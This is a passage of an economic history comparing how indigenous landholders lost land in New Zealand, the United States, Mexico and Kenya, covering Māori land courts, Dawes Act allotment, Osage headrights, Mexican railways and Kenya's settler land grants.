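After Cherokee removal, lawmakers in the United States and New Zealand increasingly used another way to acquire indigenous land. They converted land that tribes held in common into individual titles, which the owners could sell at once or after a waiting period. Some supporters believed that private property would help indigenous people prosper in a settler economy. In both countries, the owners then lost most of their remaining land.

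### One lawful buyer in New Zealand

In 1839 and early 1840, speculators expected Britain to annex New Zealand and hurried to buy land from the Māori, its indigenous people. *Conquest by Contract* (Banner, 2000) reports that the New Zealand Company gave goods worth about £45,000 for an estimated 20 million acres, or about a halfpenny an acre, and was soon selling land to settlers at £1 an acre. Many of the Māori who signed deeds for these purchases had no authority to sell.

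In the Treaty of Waitangi of 1840, Māori chiefs accepted British rule. The English text gave the Crown pre-emption, making it the only lawful buyer of Māori land. The new government recognised the Māori as owners of the whole country, about 66 million acres, and appointed a commission to examine the earlier purchases. Buyers claimed 9.3 million acres. The commission upheld claims to 468,000 acres and returned the rest to the Māori.

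For most of the next 25 years, only the government could buy Māori land. Between 1846 and 1853 it acquired 32.6 million acres, almost half the country, at an average of less than a halfpenny an acre. Most of this was in the South Island, where fewer than 3,000 people lived on 30 million acres. Walter Mantell, who made many of the purchases, estimated he had obtained land worth over £2 million for £5,000 and promises of schools and hospitals, which the government did not keep.

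Banner blames these prices more on the rules of the market than on dishonest buyers or careless sellers. Suppose land is worth 10 shillings an acre to settlers, but the tribe that owns it thinks it is worth sixpence. If several buyers compete, they will bid the price up towards 10 shillings and the tribe's mistake will cost it little, but a single buyer can get the land for sixpence.

Prices in Hawke's Bay, on the east coast of the North Island, support this argument. The government paid about sixpence an acre there between 1851 and 1862, while private buyers paid over 13 shillings between 1865 and 1873, or 27 times as much. Land values may have risen between the two periods, and the private buyers may have chosen better land. The comparison is fairer for 1871 to 1884, when the government was buying alongside private settlers but could shut them out of any block it wanted by publishing a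 notice. It paid a little over 3 shillings an acre on average, 53 percent of the private price.

Historians disagree about the government's motives. Boast, in *Te tango whenua*, thinks it probably adopted pre-emption because it was standard practice in British colonies, and partly to protect the Māori from private buyers. *Crown's Right of Pre-emption* (1998), a research report for the Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the Crown, considers legal and humanitarian motives as well as economic ones. But Banner argues that the government could have allowed competition and still policed fraud, though it would then have lost its profit on resale. By 1844 it had spent just over £4,000 on land and taken in over £40,000 from land sales.

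### The league against selling

By the mid-1850s, many North Island tribes had agreed to stop selling land. They put their land under the authority of a Māori king, who could forbid sales, and their league became known as the King movement.

Agreements not to sell usually collapse, because anyone who breaks one can sell at the higher price it has created. Here the only lawful buyer refused to pay more, so a tribe that broke the agreement would still have received the usual low price. A sale also needed broad consent within the tribe, which let a determined minority block it. Pre-emption had kept prices low, but it also helped Māori keep their land. By 1860 sales had almost stopped, just as settlers were expecting immigration to push up demand.

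War broke out that year in Taranaki, on the west coast, over a land purchase that some of the Māori owners disputed. Under the New Zealand Settlements Act of 1863, the government confiscated land from tribes it considered to be in rebellion and planned to place military settlers there. The largest confiscations were in Taranaki and Waikato, south of Auckland.

Officials also took land from tribes that had fought on the government's side, which demand for land can explain but punishment cannot. The government later returned much of the confiscated land, though not always to its original owners, and at Tauranga it soon bought a large part of what it had returned. Banner puts the confiscations at a few million acres, far less than the Crown bought. The Waitangi Tribunal concluded in 1996 that the Taranaki confiscations had been unlawful even under the government's own Act.

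### How the Native Land Court broke up group ownership

Parliament created the Native Land Court in the 1860s to decide who owned each block of Māori land and to convert customary tenure into titles like those settlers held. It also gave up pre-emption, so private buyers could purchase any block that had been through the court. Applying to the court was voluntary, but once any one person applied, everyone else with a claim to the block had to take part or risk losing it.

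Debt drove many Māori to apply for land titles. In Hawke's Bay, traders let chiefs buy building materials, brandy and suits on credit, and land was the only thing most chiefs could sell to repay them. A government inquiry there in 1873 found that in nearly all the sales it investigated, the sellers were paying off existing debts. In some districts the government bought up Māori landowners' debts to merchants, then foreclosed on the land when the owners could not pay. Once it had published a notice that it wanted a block, the owners could not sell that land to anyone else to raise the money.

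The hearing was expensive. Boast estimates that the survey alone could easily take 20 to 25 percent of a block's value. The court charged each party £1 a day during its case, and most parties also paid a lawyer. Judges sat in settler towns, sometimes for months, without a timetable, so families camped nearby until the court reached their case. Crops at home went untended and disease spread in the camps.

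Suppose a block is worth £2,000 and the survey costs £450. A hundred people spend thirteen weeks in town at 5 shillings a week each, which costs another £325. Lawyers and court fees cost £125. The owners have then spent £900, or 45 percent of the land's value, before anyone has offered to buy it.

Real cases could be worse. After a three-month sitting at Hokianga, in the far north, the owners received £13,000 for their land and went home with none of the money. According to *Native Lands Acts 1862 and 1865*, an entry in Te Ara, New Zealand's official encyclopedia, the chief Renata Kawepo won a series of cases against speculators but then had to sell much of the land to pay for the cases.

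Māori sellers could not add such costs to their prices, as sellers often do, because the government was selling millions of acres it had bought cheaply before 1865. A settler who disliked a Māori owner's price could buy from the government instead.

The court's decision could also take land from most of its owners. Under the Act of 1865, a certificate of title could name no more than ten people. For a larger group, the judges could have registered the land in the tribe's name or divided it into smaller blocks, but they usually picked ten people and gave them the whole block. Boast thinks Parliament may have meant the ten to act as trustees, but in law they became the owners and could sell without asking anyone else. In Hawke's Bay, 250 people received titles to 569,000 acres that had belonged to almost 4,000 people.

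In 1867 Parliament told the court to record the names of the other owners. Francis Fenton, the chief judge, decided this was optional. By 1870 the court had ordered 1,769 certificates, and only 84 noted that the land had more than ten owners.

An Act of 1873 ended the ten-owner rule and required the court to list every owner. But English law still let each co-owner use the entire block and sell or lease his share in it. Banner gives an example of how a settler could exploit this. Suppose 500 people own a block and each gets £2 a year from it. If the interest rate is 10 percent, each share is worth £20. A settler leases one share and puts his cattle on the whole block, so the others get only 10 shillings a year each and their shares fall to £5. He then offers £8 a share. Nobody would have accepted that before the cattle arrived, but it is more than the shares are now worth.

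This is a forced sale, although the settler has threatened nobody and broken no law. Parliament tried to prevent such sales. In 1869 it required the consent of a majority of the owners, and in 1873 the consent of all of them. The settler could get around these rules by bringing in his cattle first and collecting the signatures later.

Government agents used a simpler method, buying as many individual shares as they could. The court then divided the block between the Crown and the people who had not sold. The agents often repeated this until almost nothing was left. The remaining pieces could be hard to use. NZ Herald's *Waitangi Tribunal findings* reports that the Tribunal found the court had divided land around Taihape without preserving access to it, leaving many Māori blocks with no road.

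Before 1865 a minority of Māori owners could stop a sale, but afterwards a few owners could start a process that the rest could not stop. Colonial lawmakers in New Zealand brought this about by letting each co-owner act alone. The result was similar in England, where landowners had overcome small owners' refusals by persuading Parliament to measure consent by the value of the land each owner held.

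### How much land the Māori kept

These figures are approximate and come mainly from Banner and Boast. The 1891 figure is from the New Zealand government's *Native Lands in the North Island* (1911), and the 1920 share is from *Mā te whenua e whanake ai te whānau* on Tupu.nz, a website for Māori landowners.

| Year | Land in Māori ownership | Share of New Zealand |
|---|---|---|
| 1840 | Over 60 million acres | Nearly all |
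| 1853 | About 33 million acres | 50% |
| 1865 | About 22 million acres, before confiscations | 33% |
| 1891 | 10.8 million acres (North Island only) | 16% |
| 1911 | 7 million acres | 11% |
| 1920 | About 5.3 million acres | 8% |

According to NZHistory's *Maori land loss, 1860-2000*, the Crown and the New Zealand Company had bought nearly 99 percent of the South Island by 1865, so almost all later losses were in the North Island. Banner estimates that British buyers bought 11 million acres there from Māori through the court between 1865 and 1899.

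The first half of the table is weak evidence that rising value causes weak holders to lose land. Few settlers had reached most of the South Island when the government bought it, though officials expected to resell it at a profit. The evidence from the 1890s is better. The Wellington newspaper Dominion (1911) reported that the government had valued Māori land at £3 million in 1895, when Māori owned 9 to 10 million acres, and at £11.4 million in 1908, when they owned about 3 million fewer acres. By these figures, the average value per acre rose more than fivefold in thirteen years.

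The newspaper complained that settlers had raised the land's value by building railways and making farms, and so had given the "Maori landlord" a free gift of £8.5 million. But Māori owners gained only on land they had not sold. In the 1890s the government bought 2.3 million acres of Māori land for an average of 4 shillings an acre, while its own valuation for 1895 works out at more than 6 shillings. Private purchases were again illegal for most of that decade, and some owners got as little as a fifth of what settlers were willing to pay. The land the government bought may have been poorer than average, but the owners who sold it also missed the later rise in value.

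Population decline is another possible explanation, but the change in the law fits the timing of land sales much better. Disease and war reduced the Māori population from perhaps 80,000 in 1840 to little more than 40,000 in the 1890s, leaving fewer people to use and defend the land. But the population was falling throughout, so its decline cannot explain why sales almost stopped in the late 1850s and then resumed in large numbers after 1865.

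### Allotment and "surplus" land in the United States

Some Native American tribes had strict rules against selling land to outsiders. ICT's *How US allotment policy devastated Native lands* explains that the Cherokee and Creek passed laws in the 1830s prohibiting village leaders from selling land without the national council's permission, and executed some who broke them. In the 1880s, members of several tribes could still trade rights to use land, but only with each other.

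The General Allotment Act of 1887, usually called the Dawes Act, undermined such rules. It let the president order the division of a reservation into plots with individual titles, a process called allotment. Heads of household received 160 acres, and single adults and orphans received 80. Residents could not refuse, and officials chose plots for those who did not choose their own. Dippel, Frye and Leonard (2020), in *Property Rights without Transfer Rights*, attribute the Act to an alliance between reformers, who wanted Native Americans to become farmers like their white neighbours, and politicians and speculators, who wanted to open the reservations to white settlers.

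The government could sell the leftover land to outsiders. Suppose that 1,000 heads of household and 500 single adults live on a reservation of 500,000 acres. Their plots take up 200,000 acres. The other 300,000 become "surplus", so the tribe loses 60 percent of its land before any member sells an acre. The government held the proceeds, and Congress decided how to spend them. In 1903 the Supreme Court ruled in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* that Congress could dispose of tribal land without the tribe's consent.

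To protect the new owners from speculators, the Act kept each plot in trust for 25 years, during which the owner could not sell it. The Burke Act of 1906 let officials end the trust early if they judged an owner "competent". The owner then received a fee patent, which gave him full ownership. He could sell or mortgage the plot, but he had to pay property tax on it. A family that lived mainly on its own crops and animals might have no cash for the tax, and the county could sell the farm if the tax went unpaid. During the First World War, officials issued many fee patents to people who had not asked for them.

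According to most histories, Native Americans held 138 million acres in 1887 and 48 million in 1934, when Congress ended allotment. These figures come from the Office of Indian Affairs, whose head, John Collier, was then campaigning against allotment. They fit fairly well with the office's earlier counts of about 156 million acres in 1881, 104 million in 1890 and 78 million in 1900.

But the earlier counts also show that about 34 of the 90 million acres were lost in the first three years, when officials had allotted very little land. Most of that loss came from two cessions, by tribes in Montana in 1888 and by the Sioux in 1889, which the government might have obtained without the Dawes Act. The 90 million acres is therefore a fair measure of how much land Native Americans lost in the period, but it probably overstates the effect of allotment.

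According to the usual breakdown, about 60 million acres of the loss was surplus land or land that tribes ceded outright. Individual owners sold or lost about 27 million acres, which was about two-thirds of the land they had received. Native Americans therefore lost more land through the division of the reservations than through sales by the new owners. Tribes have since recovered some land, and UCLA Anderson Review reports that the government now holds about 56 million acres in trust.

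### Did the best land go first?

The economic historian Leonard Carlson argued in 1981 that the government first allotted the reservations settlers wanted most, and that the timing depended more on white demand for land than on whether a tribe was ready to take up farming. A book review from the Independent Institute, an American think tank, cites his work and that of the economists Lee Alston and Pablo Spiller in describing an alliance of settlers, politicians and officials that reduced Native American landholdings.

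Later research supports part of this argument. Leonard, Parker and Anderson found that reservations with poor land were less likely to be allotted, and so more often remained under tribal control. Those with the best land were more likely to become fully privately owned, while those with middling land were often divided into individual plots that stayed in trust.

Dippel and colleagues found a similar pattern within reservations, where allotted land was lower and less rugged and had better soil than land that officials never allotted. Some of this difference reflects residents' own choice of plots, although they often chose for water, firewood or wild food, according to a government-commissioned report of 1928.

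These results fit the claim that weak holders lose land when it becomes valuable, but they do not prove it. A reformer who sincerely wanted Native Americans to farm would also have started with good farmland, because 160-acre farms in a desert would have helped nobody. The government's treatment of the surplus land is better evidence of its motive. To create farmers, it could have kept the surplus for the tribe's children, who would need farms when they grew up, but it usually sold the land to settlers.

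The trust saved land but made it harder for the owners to use. When an owner died, the heirs usually inherited shares in the whole plot instead of separate pieces. If each generation has four children per person, a plot that began with one owner has 64 after three generations. If it rents for $1,600 a year, each owner gets $25, and anyone who wants to build on it may need the agreement of all the others. Turtle Talk's *New Scholarship on Property Institutions and Income Dissipation in Indian Country* (2014) summarises research by Jacob Russ and Thomas Stratmann, which found that allotted land had split into millions of shared claims.

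Māori land developed the same problem after 1873, and some blocks now have thousands of owners. Under a 1953 law, the government forced Māori whose shares were worth less than £25 to sell them to a public trustee.

Dippel and colleagues used satellite images to compare trust plots with nearby plots that had left the trust. From 1974 onwards, the share of land under cultivation was 4 percentage points lower on trust plots. The gap in land use widened over the next four decades, particularly where more banks had opened, presumably because owners could not use trust land as security for a loan. They estimate that full title would add between $973 and $4,765 to the value of an acre.

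Satellite images show whether a plot is farmed, but not whether the original family still owns it. Many plots outside the trust may be productive because the family sold them long ago to someone with more capital. The study measures how much the restrictions reduce output, but it provides much less evidence on whether the families would have been better off without them.

In another version of their research, Leonard and colleagues compared incomes across reservations between 1970 and 2010. Average incomes were highest on reservations with very little or a great deal of prime farmland, and lowest on those in between. They attribute the low incomes in the middle group to divided ownership of plots that stayed in trust.

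### Osage oil

The Osage of Oklahoma kept the most valuable part of their property but still lost much of the income from it. They had bought their reservation in 1872 with money from the sale of their land in Kansas. Prospectors had found oil on the reservation by the time Congress ordered its allotment in 1906, and Osage leaders negotiated unusual terms.

The 2,229 people on the tribal roll divided the entire surface among themselves, about 657 acres each, so there was no surplus to sell to settlers. They kept the oil and other minerals in common. Each person on the roll received an equal, inheritable share of the income, known as a headright.

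Companies could lease the right to drill without owning the land, and the Osage collected royalties. According to the journalist David Grann's *Killers of the Flower Moon* (2017), the royalties came to more than $30 million in 1923, or over $13,000 for each headright. The Osage were by then among the richest people in the world.

Congress kept many Osage from controlling their own money. Oklahoma courts appointed guardians, usually local white lawyers and businessmen, for many Osage whom officials had not certified as competent. In 1921 Congress limited how much such people could receive each year. Guardians had to approve their wards' spending, and some bought goods and resold them to their wards at several times the price. Grann cites a government study that estimated guardians had stolen at least $8 million directly from Osage accounts before 1925.

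Others murdered Osage people for their headrights. The best-known victims were relatives of Mollie Burkhart, an Osage woman whose husband was the nephew of William Hale, a rich white cattleman. Between 1921 and 1923 gunmen shot one of her sisters dead, and a bomb killed another. Her mother also died, probably of poison. Each death passed more headrights to Mollie, and Hale expected his nephew to inherit them from her. Officials counted 24 Osage murders in the early 1920s, but Grann thinks there were many more. In 1925 Congress barred non-Osage people from inheriting headrights from anyone of half or more Osage ancestry.

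Osage owners eventually sold or lost most of the surface, which they held individually. The tribe still owns all of the minerals beneath it, although the oil was worth far more. Both belonged to the same people under the same government, so the comparison is evidence against a simple version of the claim, in which the most valuable property is lost first.

Collective ownership may not have been enough to protect the Osage. Oil companies could get what they needed from a lease, so they may never have pressed Congress for the minerals as settlers had pressed it for farmland. Once nobody could buy the minerals, people who wanted the money targeted the accounts, the guardianships and the heirs instead, as Barzel's argument about thieves would predict. The federal government was also a poor trustee, and in 2011 it agreed to pay the Osage $380 million to settle claims that it had mismanaged their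 oil income and other funds.

### When individual title protects its holder

Individual title helped some Native Americans, such as the Michigan communities that had bought plots at public sales, stay where they were. They had chosen the land and could pay for it, and few settlers wanted to buy it from them. By contrast, most of the Māori who went to court had debts, and buyers were waiting for their land.

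A rule against selling therefore makes land less valuable to its owner, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how likely the owner is to lose the land without it. Suppose a plot is worth $100 to a family with full title and $70 if the family cannot sell or mortgage it, and that debt or tax may force a family with full title to sell for $40. If the chance of a forced sale is *p*, full title is worth 100 − 60*p* dollars on average, so the rule makes the family better off whenever *p* is above one-half.

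Native Americans had lost about two-thirds of their allotted land by 1934. If those losses were mostly forced sales at prices like this one, the trust was worth having. Some were surely free sales at a fair price, which would weaken the case for it. Owners also become less likely to be forced to sell as they gain cash, lawyers and votes, while the restriction does more harm as they need loans to build or buy machinery. A rule that protected a family in 1910 could therefore have been holding back its grandchildren by 1974.

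Letting owners lease land that they cannot sell may avoid much of this cost. In Palm Springs, California, the federal government had given alternate square blocks to a railway and to the Agua Caliente tribe, so the two sets of land were nearly identical. Akee (2009) compared them and found that the tribe's blocks had far fewer houses while the law allowed only short leases. In 1959 Congress permitted leases of up to 99 years. Building and land values on the tribe's blocks then caught up with those on the neighbouring blocks, and the owners kept the land.

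Groups can also keep the power to sell but use it together. New Zealand's Native Land Act of 1909 required owners to decide on sales at public meetings, which gave back some of the control they had lost in 1865. In 1913 the government exempted its own purchases from the rule and went on buying large areas until about 1920. The Native Land Court became the Māori Land Court in 1954. In Te Ao Māori News' *Māori Land Court turns 159* (2024), a former chief judge described the court's role as helping people use and manage land they own together.

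## Railways and land loss in Mexico and Kenya

In the United States and New Zealand, land rose in value over decades while lawmakers were also changing ownership rules, so it is hard to tell which caused more land loss. A railway provides a clearer test because it raises land values along a known route at a known date.

Suppose maize sells for 40 pesos a ton in a city and costs 15 to grow, and a hectare yields one ton. If mules carry it for 10 centavos per ton per kilometre, a farm 200 km away earns 5 pesos a hectare, and a farm 350 km away is not worth planting. If a train carries it for 2.5 centavos, the first farm earns 20 pesos a hectare and the second about 16. Land at the same distance from the city but far from a station gains nothing. So if weak holders lose land because its value rises, they should lose it near the line, around the time the railway is announced or built.

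### Mexican villages before the railways

Mexican villages held fields, pasture and woodland in common, some under Spanish colonial titles and some only by custom. Their main rivals were the haciendas, large private estates that produced crops and livestock for sale. The war of independence, which began in 1810, left the haciendas unable to expand. According to the historian Coatsworth, in *Los orígenes del autoritarismo moderno en México* (1975), foreign trade fell from 13 or 14 percent of national income to 7 or 8 percent. Estates could no longer borrow, and many went bankrupt. Tenants stopped paying rent, and villagers moved onto estate land. He warns that the evidence for this is fragmentary and comes mostly from the centre of the country.

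State legislatures repeatedly passed laws against communal property in these years, but the villages' land was fairly safe while land was cheap, because the estates could not have farmed more of it at a profit. This is what we would expect if weak holders lose their land when it becomes valuable. The villagers' willingness to fight probably also helped. The historian Jean Meyer counted 59 peasant uprisings between 1830 and 1876, not counting the wars in the far north and south.

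### The Lerdo law and the survey companies

The national government joined the attack in 1856 with the Lerdo law, named after the finance minister, Miguel Lerdo de Tejada. It ordered the Church and civil corporations, including villages, to sell most of their land and buildings. A tenant could buy the plot he rented at a price that made his existing rent equal to 6 percent interest on that price. He could leave the price unpaid as a mortgage at the same rate. If he did not apply within three months, someone else could claim the plot.

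Under this rule, a village that rented out a field for 60 pesos a year had to accept 1,000 pesos for it. If a railway later doubled the rent, the field would be worth 2,000 pesos, and the village would get none of the gain.

The law exempted the *ejido*, the common land around a village, but the constitution of 1857 left out that exemption. Villagers who farmed common land themselves were to receive their plots as private property, as Native Americans later did under the Dawes Act. For years many villages ignored the law or divided their land only on paper, while civil war and a French invasion kept the government busy.

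Other laws dealt with "vacant" land, which nobody held under a valid official title. A law of 1863 let an individual claim up to 2,500 hectares of it. From 1883, private companies could survey vacant land and keep a third of what they measured as payment. In 1894 the government removed the 2,500-hectare limit. If a village's colonial papers were vague or missing, its pasture could legally count as vacant.

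Coatsworth writes that vacant land, especially in the north, was worth almost nothing before the railways. Demand rose considerably once construction began, and only the national government could grant title. The historian Robert Holden calculated in a 1994 book on the surveys that the companies received about 21 million hectares, roughly a tenth of the country.

Porfirio Díaz, a general who seized power in 1876, was president for most of this period. *Agrarian Policy and Instability in Porfirian Mexico* (1982) quotes a promise he is said to have made in 1876 to take the people's side in their struggle with the haciendas. Historians disagree about whether he was personally to blame for what followed or stayed aloof from it.

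### Conflicts along the line

Mexico had about 640 km of railway in 1876 and about 5,700 km in 1884. In an earlier study, *Railroads, Landholding, and Agrarian Protest in the Early Porfiriato* (1974), Coatsworth collected reports of serious conflicts over land between villages and estates from 1877 to 1884. He measured how far each conflict was from a railway, counting both existing lines and routes for which the government had granted a concession. Of the 55 conflicts, about 60 percent were within 20 km of such a line, and all but five were within 40 km.

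He included planned routes because land can rise in value before any train runs. Well-connected owners also heard about the routes early. In Durango, Martínez del Río represented the English company that owned a large estate, Santa Catalina del Álamo. He also sat on the boards of several railways and knew that a planned extension would cross the estate and make it far more profitable. He used his political connections to defend the company's title against local people who had occupied its land.

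Indian villagers at Yautepec, in the sugar-growing state of Morelos, rebelled in 1879 as workers were building the first railway south from Mexico City. According to Coatsworth, estates were already taking land there, and the rebels demanded an "agrarian law and municipal government".

Coatsworth's 55 conflicts come to about seven a year, compared with little more than one a year in Meyer's count for 1830 to 1876. But Meyer counted only uprisings, while Coatsworth also included smaller protests, so the two figures do not show how much conflict increased.

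The clustering of conflicts near railways is also weaker evidence than it looks. Engineers ran the main lines through the central highlands, where villages and haciendas were most numerous. If half of all villages lay within 20 km of a line, half of the conflicts would probably have been there even if railways had no effect, and 60 percent would not be much more. News of a conflict also travelled more easily from places near a railway. Some conflicts may not have involved a loss of village land, since villagers may have won, or an estate may have been trying to recover land that villagers had occupied after 1810, as in Durango.

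### How a railway could hurt a village

Most of the new crops went to Mexican towns. Coatsworth found that exports mattered mainly in Yucatán, which grew henequen for rope, and in the coffee districts of Oaxaca and Chiapas. Elsewhere the railways let distant estates supply the big cities. High transport costs had previously protected small producers near those cities from competition.

In the maize example, a village 20 km from the city used to pay 2 pesos in freight and earn 23 pesos a hectare. If grain from distant estates pushes the city price down from 40 pesos to 30, the village earns 13. Its land is then worth less to the villagers, though it might be worth more to an estate that could plant another crop on a large scale. This makes a sale more likely. The sale could be voluntary, but the lost income could also leave the village in debt and less able to refuse.

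The railways also moved troops, and the government put up telegraph lines alongside them. Soldiers could now reach a revolt within days that might once have gone on for months. Coatsworth's map cannot separate this effect from the rise in land values, because both happened in the same places.

Stronger owners had better protection when the railways made their property valuable. Villagers seldom got the government's help against a powerful rival, but landowners in the northern cotton district of La Laguna did. The government had let the British-owned Tlahualilo company take as much water as it wanted from the river Nazas in return for building a canal. As cotton growing spread, other landowners, including the rich Madero family, wanted a fair share, and the government forced an agreement on the company despite protests from the British and American ambassadors.

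### How much village land was gone by 1910?

Histories written after the Mexican Revolution often stated that more than nine in ten rural families had no land by 1910. But counts of individual owners leave out people who farmed communal land. Meyer argued in 1986 that historians had also misread the census, which listed about three million field labourers. Many historians took these labourers to be landless hacienda workers, but many of them lived in villages and had some land.

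Holden's research also suggests that the survey companies took less village land than older accounts claimed. The companies worked mainly in thinly populated states in the north and south, and often avoided occupied land because a dispute would delay their payment. When villagers or other owners complained, the ministry in charge often listened. Some of the 21 million hectares was taken from villages, but the total therefore cannot be used as a measure of village losses.

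The historian Emilio Kourí argued in 2002 that much of the standard account of how villages lost their land goes back to a single 1909 book by the lawyer Andrés Molina Enríquez, who believed that Indians were not ready for private property. Later writers had repeated his account with little research into local records. Kourí then studied Papantla, in Veracruz, where the Totonac people grew vanilla. Vanilla is light and expensive, so growers could export it without a railway, and land values rose anyway. Merchants and some of the Totonac pushed to divide the common land into private plots. Others resisted, sometimes with arms, and many families ended up with nothing.

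The Papantla case supports the claim that weak holders lose their land when it becomes more valuable. But this happened there without the need for a railway, and some of the people who gained land were villagers themselves. Coatsworth's comparison of villages with estates would not capture many such losses.

Most villages in the valleys of Oaxaca still had their land in 1910, although a railway had reached the state capital in 1892. In 1975 the anthropologist Ronald Waterbury contrasted these villages with those of Morelos, where sugar estates had taken much of the land and many peasants joined the revolution. Oaxaca's valleys had no estate crop as profitable as sugar, so the railway may have raised land values less there.

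In the northern state of Chihuahua, by contrast, many villages lost land long after the railway from Mexico City to the US border opened in 1884. *The Social Origins of the 1910 Revolution in Chihuahua* (1980) cites a 1905 state law on surveying and selling municipal land, and official lists of the grants that followed. In 1908 a representative of the people of Janos complained to Díaz. The historian Friedrich Katz argued that governments had given these villagers land so that they would fight the Apache, and that officials no longer needed them once the Apache wars ended in the 1880s. This explanation fits the timing better than the railway does.

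### The Uganda Railway and the first settlers

Britain built the Uganda Railway between 1896 and 1901, from the port of Mombasa about 580 miles across what is now Kenya to Lake Victoria. It cost taxpayers more than £5 million. The government wanted it mainly to control Uganda and the source of the Nile. Surveyors had mapped a route in 1892, before there was any serious plan to settle Europeans along it.

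The railway had little to carry when it opened. Sir Charles Eliot, who governed the territory from 1901 to 1904, invited white settlers to grow crops for export so that the line would cover its costs. The railway therefore encouraged the taking of land both by making export farming possible in the highlands and by leaving the government with a debt that only more traffic could relieve.

In Kenya, officials had taken a strip a mile wide on each side of the railway. In 1899 the British government's lawyers advised that the Crown could dispose of "waste" land in a territory that had no settled government of its own, and an order of 1901 put such land under official control. The Crown Lands Ordinance of 1902 then let the governor's office sell plots of up to 1,000 acres or lease land for up to 99 years.

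The ordinance did not allow officials to sell or lease land that Africans actually occupied. But a settler's lease could include an African village, and once the families there moved away, their land became part of his farm. Farmers who left a field fallow for some years to restore the soil, as many Africans did, lost it under this rule.

Settlers obtained very large areas on these terms. The East Africa Syndicate, a London company, got about 320,000 acres in the Rift Valley. Lord Delamere, who became the settlers' leader, leased 100,000 acres for 99 years at some £200 a year, or about a halfpenny an acre.

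Near Nairobi, the government gave settlers about 60,000 acres of Kikuyu land between 1903 and 1907. About 11,000 Kikuyu lived there, and most received no compensation. Disease partly explains this loss. Smallpox and famine had killed many Kikuyu in 1898 and 1899, and others had fled to relatives further north. British officials who came with the railway saw abandoned fields and treated them as ownerless. Many survivors returned to find that a settler now held their land. But epidemics had emptied East African districts before, and survivors could return when no outsider wanted the land.

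### The Maasai agreements

The railway also crossed the grasslands of the Maasai, cattle herders who had lost many people and most of their animals to disease in the 1890s. In 1904 the government signed an agreement with Olonana, a religious leader whom it treated as their paramount chief, and other Maasai representatives. The Maasai would leave the central Rift Valley for two reserves "away from the railway line", one on the Laikipia plateau to the north and one south of the railway. The agreement promised them the reserves "so long as the Masai as a race shall exist". The government had already promised the Syndicate land in the valley before the Maasai agreed to leave.

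Settlers soon wanted Laikipia as well. In a second agreement, in 1911, Maasai leaders gave it up in return for a larger southern reserve. By 1913 officials had moved about 10,000 people south, along with more than a million cattle and sheep. In her 2006 book on the two moves, the historian Lotte Hughes estimates that they cost the Maasai at least half of their land. The southern reserve was drier and had more cattle disease, so its size overstates what they received.

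Some of the Maasai went to court in 1913 and argued that the second agreement was invalid because the signatories could not bind the rest. The judges ruled that both agreements were treaties with a foreign power, which a local court could not enforce. The Cherokee had also signed treaties about their land, and in 1831 the US Supreme Court refused to hear their case for the opposite reason, that they were not a foreign state.

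### Tenants of the Crown

In 1915 a new Crown Lands Ordinance extended the maximum farm lease to 999 years. It also redefined Crown land to include all the land that Africans occupied and all the reserves. By then the government had granted settlers nearly 5 million acres.

The effect on African owners became clear in 1921, in a court case between Kikuyu. Isaka Wainaina claimed he owned some land under Kikuyu custom and asked the court to remove another family from it. Chief Justice Barth ruled that the ordinance of 1915 and Britain's annexation of Kenya in 1920 had ended all African rights to such land. The people living on it were "tenants at will of the Crown", whom the government could in principle evict at any time. No settler was involved in the case, and nobody had paid for the rights the court declared extinct.

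The government fixed the boundaries of the reserves in 1926, at about 47,000 square miles. In 1930 it passed a law that set them aside for Africans for ever and required the government to replace any land it took from them with land of equal value. Prospectors found gold soon afterwards at Kakamega, in a western reserve, and in December 1932 the legislature changed the law so that the government could take land for mining without giving other land in return.

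### Did the railway cause the losses?

The order of events suggests that the main line in Kenya brought the settlers, because Britain chose the route to reach Uganda and the settlers came afterwards. A 2017 study by the economists Remi Jedwab, Edward Kerby and Alexander Moradi also relied on the reason for the route. It found that European settlers clustered near the railway and that towns grew up around them.

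Land quality mattered as well. Between the coast and the highlands, the line crossed a wide belt of dry bush where hardly any Europeans wanted to farm, and most of the people there kept their land. Officials with the same powers and views on race therefore took land in the highlands but mostly left it alone in the dry bush. Ideology alone does not easily explain this difference. The railway may not fully explain it either, because the cool, healthy highland climate also attracted Europeans.

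Later branch lines ran to land that settlers had already taken. Boer families from South Africa began to farm the Uasin Gishu plateau in 1908, but the railway reached its main town, Eldoret, only in 1924. The railway raised the value of land that settlers there already held, and anyone who inferred from a map that it caused the land loss would have cause and effect backwards. Laikipia was also some way from the track when the Maasai lost it.

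Uganda depended on the same railway as Kenya and had the same colonial power, but few Europeans got land there. African farmers began growing cotton in about 1904 and sent it by steamer and train to Mombasa. Under an agreement of 1900, Britain had recognised the king and chiefs of Buganda, the most powerful kingdom, as private owners of nearly half its area. The chiefs were strong holders because they had an army that Britain had needed as an ally. But the peasants became the chiefs' tenants, and as cotton made the land more valuable, chiefs demanded more rent and produce until a law of 1928 limited these payments. In the Gold Coast, too, African farmers grew the export crop and kept their land.

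### Taking land to get labour

Settlers needed workers as well as land, and farmers with enough land had little reason to work for them. Suppose a family earns 100 shillings a year from its plot. A settler has to offer more than 100 for a year's work. If he takes part of the plot and the family can earn only 60 from the rest, he can hire them for a little over 60. With 20 such families, he saves about 800 shillings a year, even if he leaves the land idle.

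Lord Delamere told an official commission on labour in 1912 and 1913 that there would never be a satisfactory supply of workers if every African had enough land to live on, and he asked for smaller reserves. Taxes also pushed Africans to work for settlers, because a household often had to earn the cash for its hut tax on a settler's farm. Settlers might still have competed for workers and driven wages back up, but in 1921 their employers' groups agreed to cut African wages by a third.

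Coatsworth describes the same motive in Mexico. When farming became more profitable, he writes, some estates took the land that villagers lived on, both to gain workers and to extend their own fields. In both countries, then, a stronger party could want land even if the land itself was worth little to him. The land's price would not predict its loss, but the price of the crops on his other fields might, because that price determined how many workers he wanted.

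Settlers in Kenya left much of their land uncultivated, which fits the labour motive but also fits speculation, since a speculator can wait for prices to rise. Many settlers, however, let African families stay on the land, with their own huts, crops and animals, in return for work. This suggests the labour motive, because an owner who was only waiting to sell would have had little use for families who might later claim a right to stay. A 1918 law required these "squatters", some of whom were living where their parents had farmed, to work at least 180 days a year for the owner.

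## How Gold Coast farmers kept their land through the cocoa boom

While settlers were taking land in Kenya, cocoa made forest land far more valuable in the Gold Coast, now southern Ghana. African chiefs and farmers kept most of this land. If weak holders always lost land that became valuable, they would have lost it, because they held it by custom under a British government that twice tried to bring it under state control.

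### The land bills of the 1890s

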